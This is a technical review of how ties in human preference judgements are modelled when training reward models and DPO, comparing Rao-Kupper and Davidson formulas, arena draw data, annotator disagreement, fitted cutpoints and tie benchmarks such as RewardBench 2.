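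They suggest another explanation, that α makes TODO more robust to wrong labels. The formula gives little support for this. If the reward model puts the first response 4 points ahead and the label wrongly names the second, the loss is 4.51 with α = 0.5 and 4.02 under Bradley-Terry. The gradient towards the wrong winner is also slightly larger with α = 0.5. Labelling close pairs as ties could protect against noise, because a named winner is most often arbitrary on those pairs, but this requires ties in the data.

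In the TODO experiments, performance was rather insensitive to α between 0.1 and 0.8. Under the model, annotators would call evenly matched responses a tie 5% of the time at α = 0.1 and 38% of the time at α = 0.8. If accuracy is about the same at both ends, TODO's success can't depend on accurately modelling how often annotators tie. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the gain on data without ties, because an offset of 0.1 strengthens the gradient from a win by only 5–10%, which seems too small to matter much.

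### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues, whose theorem describes the bias from random forced choices, tested the Rao-Kupper loss on ties in a third way. In October 2024 they took a conventional preference dataset, in which every pair had a winner, and used strong open-weight language models in place of human judges to mark the ties. They then fine-tuned models on the relabelled data with the Rao-Kupper loss and with Bradley-Terry, and report that the Rao-Kupper loss gave consistently and significantly better results.

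The tie loss here has access to both the original label, which records the winning response, and a language model's judgement that the two responses are about equal. A Bradley-Terry loss with a named winner cannot use that judgement, but a soft label can. The experiment therefore supports using the language models' judgements more than it supports the particular formula that turns them into a loss.

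Such judgements may not match people's. One of the paper's examples of a near-tie, from HH-RLHF, concerns the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several, such as the evils and temptations of London; the other talks about poverty and homelessness. The average difference between their scores across ten reward models is 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.36, so probably none of the models scores one much higher than the other. But the two texts are very different, and a teacher marking them might well have a strong preference.

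Liu and colleagues name the lack of experiments on human tie labels as their main limitation. They attribute it to the scarcity of such datasets and the cost of collecting and evaluating new ones. Scarcity doesn't fully explain the gap, because Chatbot Arena votes include many ties chosen by visitors. Those votes are messier than a purpose-built dataset because they compare different chatbots on uncontrolled prompts.

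### Tie data, tie formulas or regularisation

Less drift from the reference model cannot alone explain the better results, because adding ties to plain DPO also reduced drift but made its translations and summaries worse. The loss must also handle ties without treating either response as the winner. In the GSM8K test, where the aim is to preserve what the model already does well, most of the benefit may come from limiting drift on the right problems.

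On the classification test, averaged over both rules and all three values of β, adding ties to plain DPO raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and then replacing its loss with the matching tie-aware one added another 5.5. The thresholds favour the second step because they were designed for the tie-aware losses. For DPO-D, the second step amounts to splitting each tie evenly and rescaling the rewards, which needs no tie formula.

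The gains on data without ties suggest that the offset on wins is another cause. Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report that some form of offset improved DPO when every pair had a winner. A developer can add an offset without collecting any ties.

Chen and colleagues found similar task performance for the Rao-Kupper (DPO-RK) and Davidson (DPO-D) variants, and in their plots both stayed closer to the reference model than DPO without ties. Each variant classified pairs best under its own rule, and DPO-D led DPO-RK by 0.7 points at β = 0.1, 2.6 at β = 0.5 and 4.2 at β = 1. The raw reward differences are larger under DPO-D, but dividing the average difference on clear pairs by the standard deviation on ties removes the effect of scale. The resulting ratios for DPO-D and DPO-RK are 2.3 and 2.2 at β = 0.1, and 2.0 and 1.8 at β = 1. These experiments were unlikely to distinguish the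 two formulas, which disagree mainly about ties between badly matched responses, because the researchers built their ties from the best-matched ones.

The same choice arises in reward models for images and video, but without a reference model to complicate it. *Reward Lightning* uses a tie loss for video, while *EditReward* includes each tie twice with opposite winners, which is equivalent to a soft label with double weight. Comparing these losses requires a soft-label Bradley-Terry model trained on the same ties, with the tie weight and reward scale tuned separately. An improvement over a Bradley-Terry model that discards ties or assigns them arbitrary winners would not show that the tie formula caused it.

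## What an "equal" judgement means

For a single tied pair, every loss described so far is lowest when the reward difference d is zero. Training on ties therefore assumes that annotators answer "equal" because the two responses are about equally good. But annotators also answer "equal" for other reasons, and some pairs are recorded as ties even though no annotator answered "equal".

### Five ways to arrive at a tie

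Suppose a user asks for 17 × 6 and both responses give 102. An annotator who answers "equal" is right, and the two rewards should be close. The tie models describe this case well.

If both responses cite an invented court case, an annotator who calls them equal may have compared them and found them equally bad, or may have rejected both without comparing them. In the second case, responses with rewards of −1 and −4 could be called equal because both fall below a bar of 0, even though their rewards are 3 apart. The loss depends only on the difference in reward, d, so two useless responses produce the same gradient as two excellent ones with the same d.

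An "equal" judgement is harder to interpret when it involves a trade-off, such as when one response is accurate but curt and the other is friendly but contains a small mistake. The annotator may feel that the merits balance, or may be unable to weigh them against each other. Correcting the mistake and asking again would help to tell which. In a threshold model without noise, both versions of the friendly response can tie with the curt one only if the correction raises the score by at most 2c. If annotators clearly value the correction more than that and still answer "equal" both times, no single score per response can describe their preferences.

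A hurried annotator might answer "equal" 5% of the time without reading. For a pair with a true d of 4 and many judgements, the Rao-Kupper loss with c fixed at ln 3 then gives an estimate of 3.3, and Davidson's loss with ν fixed at 1 gives 3.7. These answers don't affect a developer who discards ties, because they leave the ratio of wins to losses unchanged.

Averaging can also create ties. Suppose half the population slightly prefers a blunt answer, the other half slightly prefers a gentle one, and nobody thinks they are equal. Three randomly chosen annotators will split two to one 75% of the time, and rounding their average, as in HelpSteer2, then gives a tie. The average preference in the population is indeed zero, but a 75% tie rate suggests that the two answers are nearly identical, even though everyone prefers one of them.

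### What draws track in arena votes

Tang and colleagues tested whether a draw between two chatbots is evidence that they are equally strong. They replayed three sets of arena votes in order: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images. Before each vote, they predicted a win, loss or draw from the chatbots' current ratings. Rating systems normally move two ratings closer together after a draw, so they ran four systems with and without these updates.

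Skipping the updates for draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset, even though the test still included draws. For Bradley-Terry on search votes, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so using less data does not explain the gain.

Elo had the largest average relative gain, at 3.0%, and TrueSkill the smallest, at 0.5%. Elo counts a draw as half a win for each side, while TrueSkill is the only one of the four systems whose model includes a draw margin. The researchers suggest that Elo gained most because it does not track uncertainty. A simpler explanation also fits the results, which is that draws do more harm when a system counts them as half-wins than when it models them.

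To find out what does predict draws, they had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 text queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. They were not significantly more common on the hardest queries, where one might expect both chatbots to fail. The difference between the chatbots' ratings hardly mattered, as draws were less common (by 4–11%) only among the most unequal tenth of pairings.

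Tang and colleagues conclude that draws are mostly a property of the query. The weak link between draws and ratings is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a threshold model predicts it too. In the text votes, the higher-rated chatbot won only about 61% of decisive contests. Suppose evenly matched chatbots draw 35% of the time. The Rao-Kupper model then predicts 34% draws for a pair whose decisive votes split 61 to 39, and 32% for a 70 to 30 split. The fall from 35% to 32% is a relative drop of 8%, which is within the range observed for the most unequal pairings.

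The finding about easy queries does not undermine tie losses for reward models either. An arena rating describes a chatbot across all prompts, so a draw on an easy question reveals little about the chatbot. A reward model scores particular responses, so if two responses both answer an easy question correctly, their rewards should be close.

The finding raises a doubt about using one cutpoint for every prompt. A shared cutpoint can handle the finding if responses to easy, factual questions differ less, but not if visitors need a larger difference before they name a winner on such questions. These votes are consistent with either explanation.

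### When annotators disagree

Disagreement is common in preference data, and much of it is not caused by carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a pair tied. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response separately, so the study took the difference between an annotator's two ratings as a preference.

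A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Three authors classified the causes of disagreement in a sample of 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. Length or level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Ambiguous tasks contributed to 20% and 22% respectively, and errors in a response to 14% and 24%. Closer reading might settle some disagreements about errors, but not those about how long an answer should be.

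Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these datasets and measured how far apart they scored the responses. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response a 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66% when most of them judged the responses tied. The smaller reward differences for ties that annotators agreed on support the premise behind tie losses, although 66% is still well above an even chance.

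A reward model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most rated the responses equally. A developer who records split votes as "equal" therefore combines them with ties, even though this model scored the two kinds of pair differently.

Language model judges may produce a third mixture. On MultiPref, one such judge named a winner in 74% of diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs with an agreed winner, but in only 43% of agreed ties. The differences were smaller on HelpSteer2. Ties labelled by a language model, as in some experiments with the Rao-Kupper loss, may therefore leave out most of the pairs on which people disagree.

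Training on every judgement instead of the majority label did not help Bradley-Terry find diverging pairs. This is unsurprising, because d = 0 can mean either that the two responses are nearly identical or that annotators are evenly split between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a reward model that gives each response a mean and a variance. Its errors are normal and its cutpoints are fixed at ±0.5 and ±1.5, but the noise varies from pair to pair, so evenly matched responses can tie at different rates.

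On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' preferences about as accurately as Bradley-Terry (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at identifying diverging pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 against 0.458. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random diverging pair above a random undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.615 is still too low to sort individual ties reliably.

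### Which tie model fits observed votes

In the largest direct comparison of Rao-Kupper and Davidson, Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to 1,374,996 arena votes on 129 chatbots; 20.4% of the votes were ties. They also fitted versions in which the tie parameter depends on the two chatbots, with 1, 10 or 20 parameters for each chatbot. The table gives the average loss per vote on all the data and the typical error in the number of ties per pair of chatbots on a test set of 10% of the data.

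| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper: loss | Davidson: loss | Rao-Kupper: test error | Davidson: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared by all pairs | 1.0095 | 1.0100 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| 1 per chatbot | 1.0106 | 1.0077 | 74.3 | 42.7 |
| 10 per chatbot | 1.0055 | 1.0057 | 32.1 | 31.4 |
| 20 per chatbot | 1.0050 | 1.0052 | 66.4 | 73.4 |

With one shared parameter, Rao-Kupper fits slightly better. The gap of 0.0005 per vote adds up to nearly 700 units of log-likelihood, far too much to be chance if the votes are independent. The practical difference is tiny, though, because the typical probability given to the recorded answer is 36.44% under Rao-Kupper and 36.42% under Davidson. Ameli and colleagues point out that the much lower Bradley-Terry losses in the same study, 0.64 to 0.66, are not comparable because Bradley-Terry predicts only two answers.

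Letting the tie rate vary matters much more than the choice of formula. Ten parameters per chatbot roughly halve the test error for both models, while twenty overfit. The version with one parameter per chatbot can fit worse than the shared-parameter version because it does not include that version as a special case. The improvement is less clear in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights every pair of chatbots equally. For Rao-Kupper, the divergence is 0.0316 with a shared parameter and 0.0317 with ten per chatbot, so the gain is concentrated in pairs with many votes.

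None of this changes the rankings much. Any two of the 30 models in the study rank at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order.

Only part of this result carries over to reward models, namely that tie rates vary in ways the score difference does not explain. Each pair of chatbots has about 400 votes on average, whereas most pairs of responses have one or a few judgements, and a reward model has to score responses it has never seen. A reward model can also reshape its scores to suit either formula, so Rao-Kupper's small lead is no reason to prefer it in training.

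Davidson's model did much worse in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022), which ranked classification algorithms by how often one was more accurate than another on a dataset. The paper compared Davidson's model with three simple rules: count a tie as a win for both sides, count it as half a win for each, or drop it. With 16 algorithms and 132 datasets, 90% prediction intervals contained 85–95% of the observed counts under the simple rules but only 38% under Davidson's model.

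The Davidson model also scored far worse on WAIC, an estimate of predictive fit for which lower is better, at 4,730 against 760 to 824 for the simple rules. These scores are not directly comparable, because the simple rules remove ties from the data before fitting and only Davidson has to predict how many there are.

There may also be a mistake in the model. Wainer labels Davidson's formula for P(first) as the probability of a win given no tie. If the code used it that way, two equal algorithms with a one-in-three chance of a tie would each win a third of the untied comparisons, leaving the remaining third unaccounted for. This error alone would produce a poor fit.

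Even if the code was right, these ties differ from human judgements. Wainer created most of them with a rule that two algorithms tie if their difference in accuracy is small relative to its variation across test folds. The natural match for such data would be a threshold model such as Rao-Kupper, which he did not test. The study is therefore weak evidence against Davidson's model for reward training.

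### One cutpoint for all annotators

Using one cutpoint for all annotators is only correct if they are equally willing to name a winner. Suppose instead that one annotator has c = 0.3, another has c = 2, and each judges half of the comparisons. The table compares their pooled tie rate with the tie rates of two models matched to it at d = 0.

| d | Annotator with c = 0.3 | Annotator with c = 2 | Pooled | Rao-Kupper, c = 0.98 | Davidson, ν = 0.84 |
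|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.149 | 0.762 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.684 | 0.401 | 0.375 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.099 | 0.262 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.120 |

At d = 3, the pooled annotators tie in 14.5% of comparisons, while the single-cutpoint model predicts 9.9%. Nine in ten of the pooled annotators' ties come from the annotator with c = 2. The pooled rate lies between the predictions of the single-cutpoint and Davidson models, so a developer could mistake differences in annotators' thresholds for evidence in favour of Davidson.

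The effect on the rewards depends on which annotator judges which pairs. If both annotators see every kind of pair and c stays fixed at 0.98, the Rao-Kupper loss estimates a true reward difference of 1 as 0.87 and a true difference of 3 as 2.6. Both estimates are about 13% too small, which is close to a harmless change of scale.

But suppose the annotator with c = 2 judges all the coding prompts and the annotator with c = 0.3 judges everything else. A true difference of 3 is then estimated as 2.0 on coding prompts and 3.7 elsewhere. The order of responses within each prompt stays the same, but reinforcement learning would push much harder on the non-coding prompts even though the true differences are equal. A shared cutpoint is therefore a bigger concern for projects that assign specialists to particular subjects than for projects that assign work at random.

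### Noise or a cutpoint for each prompt

The difficulty of judging also varies between prompts. The noise scale q of Khorasani and colleagues allows for this, and with three answers it gives

P(first) = σ((d − c)/q) and P(second) = σ((−d − c)/q)

One could instead keep the noise the same for every prompt and give each prompt its own cutpoint. We can't tell from the answers which model is right, because they determine only the ratios d/q and c/q. Suppose annotators choose "first" 23% of the time, "equal" 73% and "second" 4%. Then d/q is 1 and c/q is 2.2. The prompt could have the usual cutpoint of 1.1 and half the usual noise, in which case d is 0.5, or the usual noise and a cutpoint of 2.2, in which case d is 1.

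Both explanations predict the same percentages, so we cannot tell which is right by collecting more judgements of the same pair. Other pairs from the same prompt don't help either, because all their differences would double together. The size of the reward differences is therefore arbitrary if both q and c are free for every prompt.

Fixing c in reward units solves the problem in principle. The log odds of "first" against the other two answers are (d − c)/q, and those of "second" are (−d − c)/q. They add up to −2c/q, so a known c gives q. Wins and losses alone determine only d/q.

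Khorasani and colleagues prove a more general result for known margins, the leads that a winner must have. The margins determine q unless adding to each response's reward its own constant could produce all of them. The margins from a tie threshold c do determine q, because "first" requires a lead of c in one direction and "second" requires the same lead in the other, and no constants can produce both. However, the theorem assumes that the value inside σ is known for each comparison, whereas real datasets contain only the answers, usually for one pair of responses per prompt.

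The interpretation of c also matters, because annotators who become more cautious when they are uncertain may require a lead of c times q. The win probability would then be σ(d/q − c), and evenly matched responses would tie equally often on every prompt, regardless of noise. In that case, noise could not explain why near-copies tie but a blunt answer and a gentle one do not.

Khorasani and colleagues keep the predicted q between ½ and 2 and hold its geometric mean at 1. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their best method won 65.3% of comparisons with plain DPO on 800 prompts. The same method with constant q won 56.6%. A reward model judged the comparisons, each method had one training seed, and the data contained no ties.

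They also warn that the fitted q may reflect errors in the preliminary models they used to estimate it. They prove that differences in response length alone can distort q unless each log-probability ratio is divided by the response's length. So the experiment supports adjusting the loss to the prompt, but it doesn't show that q measures the annotators' noise.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to keep each annotator's answer, with an anonymous identifier, instead of an average. A developer can then tell a split vote from an agreed tie and fit a cutpoint for each annotator. Noise and cutpoint are easier to separate for an annotator than for a prompt, because a pair has the same d whoever judges it. A noisier annotator's answers change more gradually as d increases.

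The main drawback of fitting a separate cutpoint for each annotator is the amount of data it needs. With a true cutpoint of ln 3, 100 judgements of evenly matched pairs give a standard error of about 0.13 for one annotator's cutpoint, and 20 judgements give 0.30. It therefore makes sense to pull each estimate towards the group average, more strongly for annotators with few judgements. Separate cutpoints are impractical for arena visitors who vote once or twice. They also cannot represent differences in taste, because they change how readily an annotator names a winner but not which response the annotator prefers.

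A separate model for whether there is a winner is more flexible. Arnaudo and colleagues fit a baseline for each feature of a document, but in a reward model the baseline could depend on the prompt or the annotator instead. It would then account for the extra ties on easy questions or from hurried annotators, so those ties would pull the rewards together less.

The baseline has to depend on something that many pairs share, and the developer has to decide what that is. If the baseline can take any value for each pair, it can account for every tie by itself, and ties no longer affect d. Under Davidson's model, training then reduces to Bradley-Terry on the decisive comparisons, with extra parameters.

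More answer options address the problem at its source. A "both bad" answer could carry information about absolute quality, which comparisons alone cannot provide. With a bar b for an acceptable score, its loss could be

−ln σ(b − r₁) − ln σ(b − r₂)

which lowers both scores without requiring them to be equal. "Both good" would do the reverse. But people's standards change. With a fixed bar, the rise in "both are bad" votes in the Chatbot Arena log would look like a decline in the responses, so b would have to vary over time.

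An "unsure" option would separate annotators who cannot judge from those who see no difference. The developer could leave "unsure" answers out of the reward loss, but annotators might use the option to skip difficult pairs, and the remaining data would overrepresent easy ones. The developer could check for this by giving the same annotators more time on a sample of the "unsure" pairs and counting how many they can then judge.

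## Testing whether a reward model recognises ties

Reward model benchmarks usually report pairwise accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024) counts an item as correct when the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so random guessing gets 50%. This rule uses only the sign of the reward difference d and excludes tied pairs, so a reward model could score the two responses in every tied pair 10 points apart without losing accuracy. Training on ties may still improve pairwise accuracy by helping the network rank other pairs, but pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether tied responses get similar rewards, which is what tie losses are designed to achieve.

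### Measures that count ties

Suppose two reward models, A and B, both use the Rao-Kupper model with c = ln 3 and score the same six held-out pairs.

| Recorded answer | d under model A | d under model B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 |
| First | 2 | 2 |
| First | 2 | 2 |
| First | −2 | −2 |
| Equal | 0 | 4 |
| Equal | 1 | −2 |

Both models rank three of the four decisive pairs correctly. They differ only on the tied pairs, where model A gives the two responses similar scores and model B gives them scores that are far apart.

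| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, ties dropped | 75% | 75% |
| Three-way accuracy | 83% | 50% |
| Mean error in answer levels | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| Predicted number of ties (2 recorded) | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Three-way accuracy is the share of pairs for which the predicted answer matches the recorded one, where the prediction is "equal" if d lies between −c and c. The mean error is the average number of levels by which predictions are off. On a three-answer scale, confusing a tie with a win is an error of one level and naming the wrong winner is an error of two. On a seven-answer scale, the error can be as large as six.

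The negative log-likelihood is the training loss calculated on new answers. It needs no rule for turning probabilities into predictions, and it penalises confident mistakes. Model B's loss is higher than the 1.10 produced by giving each of the three possible answers a probability of one third. Before comparing plain Bradley-Terry on this measure, a developer has to add a tie parameter and fit it on separate data.

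To check the calibration of tie rates, a developer groups held-out pairs by predicted tie probability and counts the recorded ties in each group. Among pairs with a predicted probability of about 40%, about 40% should be ties. A model that predicts the overall tie rate for every pair passes this check even though it can't tell ties from wins, so calibration is only informative alongside the log-likelihood.

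Three-way accuracy has a weakness when ties are uncommon. If c is below ln 2, the most accurate predictions include no ties, so a reward model with excellent tie probabilities gets the same score as one with no tie outcome, provided both prefer the same response in each pair.

### A cutoff chosen after training

A reward model with no tie outcome can still predict ties if the developer treats small reward differences as ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) introduced tie calibration, a way of choosing the cutoff, to compare automatic metrics that score machine translations. Professional translators had given equal scores to 53% of the pairs of English-German translations, and in three-quarters of those cases neither translation contained an error. But the metrics that output decimal scores almost never produced exact ties.

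Tie calibration tries each observed score difference as a cutoff. For each one, it counts every pair with a smaller difference as a tie and calculates the three-way accuracy. It keeps the cutoff with the highest accuracy. The name is slightly misleading, because the procedure predicts answers, not probabilities.

Deutsch and colleagues use a small example to show why ties should count. People give six translations error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first metric gets 14 right and the second gets 9. Dropping the six pairs that people scored equally reverses the comparison, because the second metric then ranks all nine remaining pairs correctly and the first only eight.

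Tie calibration raises the second metric's number of correct pairs only from 9 to 10, even with the best cutoff, because the metric scores the four equally good translations as far apart as the others. Any cutoff that treats the equal translations as tied also treats some unequal ones as tied. The same limit applies to reward models, where a cutoff can separate ties from wins only if training has already given tied pairs smaller reward differences.

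On the English-German data, the best metric reached 60.5% accuracy after tie calibration, while calling every pair a tie scored 53.4%. Three-way accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the test set's tie rate.

The best cutoff can also change between datasets. For the metric BLEURT-20, the cutoffs chosen on the 2021 and 2022 English-German data differed by 0.03, and swapping them changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese-English, the cutoffs did not transfer. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this was because the tie rate was 23% in 2021 and 41% in 2022. In the 2021 data, predicting ties hardly ever improved accuracy, much as the Rao-Kupper model implies when c is below ln 2.

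Deutsch and colleagues choose the cutoff on the test set so that the comparison is fair to metrics that rarely produce ties. A developer who plans to use the predicted ties should choose it on separate data with a similar tie rate. The cutoff is also not an estimate of c. Under the Rao-Kupper model with c = ln 3, or about 1.10, the most accurate cutoff is 0.85, the score difference at which "equal" stops being the most probable answer.

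With a cutoff of 1.5 on the score difference, a response scoring 1 ties with responses scoring 0 and 2, but those two do not tie with each other. A cutoff therefore does not sort responses into groups of equal quality, and neither do cutpoints learned during training.

### The ties subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a test of ties that needs no cutoff. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. The researchers wrote the 102 prompts in the ties subset with help from AI models. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A good reward model should give all the correct colours similar scores, clearly above those of the wrong answers.

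The score for this subset is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose the correct answers "red", "green" and "blue" score 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, a spread of 0.8. If the incorrect answer "brown" scores 1.0, it is 1.2 below the lowest correct answer, and the reward model passes both checks. If "brown" scores 1.8, the gap is only 0.4, and the model passes only the first.

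Multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change the result, so the test can compare reward models with different scales. But this also means a model can pass despite large score differences between correct answers. A reward model that puts "red" 5 points above "green" still passes if the wrong colours are 6 points below "green", although under Bradley-Terry a lead of 5 means 99% of annotators would prefer "red". The subset also covers only equally correct answers, the easiest kind of tie to interpret. Equally bad answers, trade-offs and split votes need other tests.

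In the 2025 results, the reward model with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model used as a judge, had the highest ties score among the leading models, at 90.6. Judges may have an advantage on ties because, when Malik and colleagues prompted them to rate responses from 1 to 10, they often gave several responses the same rating, which leaves no gap between the correct answers. With only 102 prompts, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance.

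Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the ties scores for three base models, each trained on two collections of comparisons separately and on both together. Each score comes from the best of several training runs.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
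| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Scores range from 56.0 to 87.6 without any tie loss. Model size also affects the score; with both collections, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model scored 83.1. An experiment on tie losses therefore has to hold the base model and the data fixed, or their effects could easily hide the effect of the loss.

Some later work leaves the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests language models as judges, excludes it because it "does not fit our evaluation setting". In the other five subsets, the task is to pick the one correct response out of four, which does not work for prompts with several correct answers.

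### Cutpoints fitted afterwards

Developers could keep training with Bradley-Terry if cutpoints added afterwards worked as well as an ordinal loss. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2's seven-level labels. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, froze them, and fitted six cutpoints to their reward differences by maximum likelihood. On 448 test pairs, they compared these models with one that had learned its rewards and symmetric cutpoints together.

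The last row of the table is an addition, for a rule that answers "equal" every time.

| Method | Mean error | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, cutpoints afterwards | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin loss, cutpoints afterwards | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, cutpoints afterwards | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordinal loss, joint training | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
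| Always "equal" | about 1.4 | 21.4% | about 55% | about 83% |

The exact accuracy in the last row follows from the size of the dataset. Wang and colleagues dropped the validation pairs that averaged to zero, which left 352 of the 448, so 96 are ties. The other figures in the row are estimates from the spread of labels in the whole dataset.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that joint training captures distinctions that cutpoints fitted afterwards cannot recover. The joint model does beat a constant rule of always answering "equal" by 8 points in exact accuracy. But all three alternatives do worse than that rule on every measure, which suggests that the researchers made a mistake in fitting or applying the cutpoints.

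The problem is clearest in the scaled-loss model. A prediction with the correct winner is always within two levels of the recorded answer. Only 44% of this model's predictions were that close, so it predicted the correct winner in at most 56% of the decisive pairs, which is hardly better than chance. The mismatch between differences and labels in the paper's description probably did not affect the fitting, because the margin-loss model's predictions were within two levels of the recorded answer on 95.7% of the training pairs, which would be nearly impossible with mismatched signs.

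The scale of the rewards is one likely cause of the poor results. Joint training lets the network adjust its scores to suit the fixed noise of the ordered logit, but here the network was frozen and the fitting procedure included no scale parameter. Suppose the true d is 0 for half the pairs and 2 for the other half, with c = ln 3, so that their tie rates are 50% and 25%. If a frozen reward model inflates every difference fivefold, c should be 5.5. Maximum likelihood without rescaling gives a c of about 1.7 and predicts tie rates of 68% and nearly zero. Fitting a multiplier for d as well recovers the correct rates.

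Another likely cause is that the researchers fitted the cutpoints on the same pairs they used to train the reward models. A network that has partly memorised those pairs separates them more cleanly than new ones, so the cutpoints don't suit the differences it produces on the test set. The mean error of the margin-loss model rose from 0.994 on the training pairs to 2.181 on the test pairs. Joint training has the same weakness, and its error rose from 0.443 to 1.060.

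A fairer comparison would freeze every model, including the jointly trained one, and fit a multiplier and symmetric cutpoints for each on pairs that none of them had seen. Refitting these parameters for the jointly trained model would show whether its advantage comes from its rewards or only from its cutpoints. The comparison should also include plain Bradley-Terry, with and without soft labels for ties, which Afsharrad and colleagues left out of this test.

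In theory, fitting the cutoff after training should work well if annotators follow Davidson's model, because discarding ties then leaves d unbiased. But a network may still score unfamiliar tied pairs far apart, as plain DPO did on translations when its training data had no ties, and no choice of cutoff can fix that.

### What happens to the policy

All these tests examine the reward model before anyone uses it to train a language model, or policy. To check how well their benchmark predicts later results, Malik and colleagues compared the scores of 113 reward models with task performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. The overall score correlated strongly with performance (0.87). The score on the ties subset correlated less strongly, which they attribute to the fact that none of the tasks required a comparable skill.

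The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict from benchmark scores. Seventeen reward models were used to train policies from a language model that averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced policies that all averaged close to 60. Three others scored 69 to 73 on the benchmark but were built on a different base model from the policy's, and their policies averaged 54.5 to 56.4.

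Even a reward model that passes every tie test could make a policy favour one of several equally good answers. Malik and colleagues used a drift penalty of β = 0.05. If training reached its optimum, a reward difference of 0.5 between "red" and "green" would multiply the odds between them by e^10, or about 22,000, even though two answers that close would count as tied under a cutpoint of ln 3. To find out whether a tie loss preserves variety, a developer would have to train policies using reward models trained with each kind of loss and count how often each policy names each colour.
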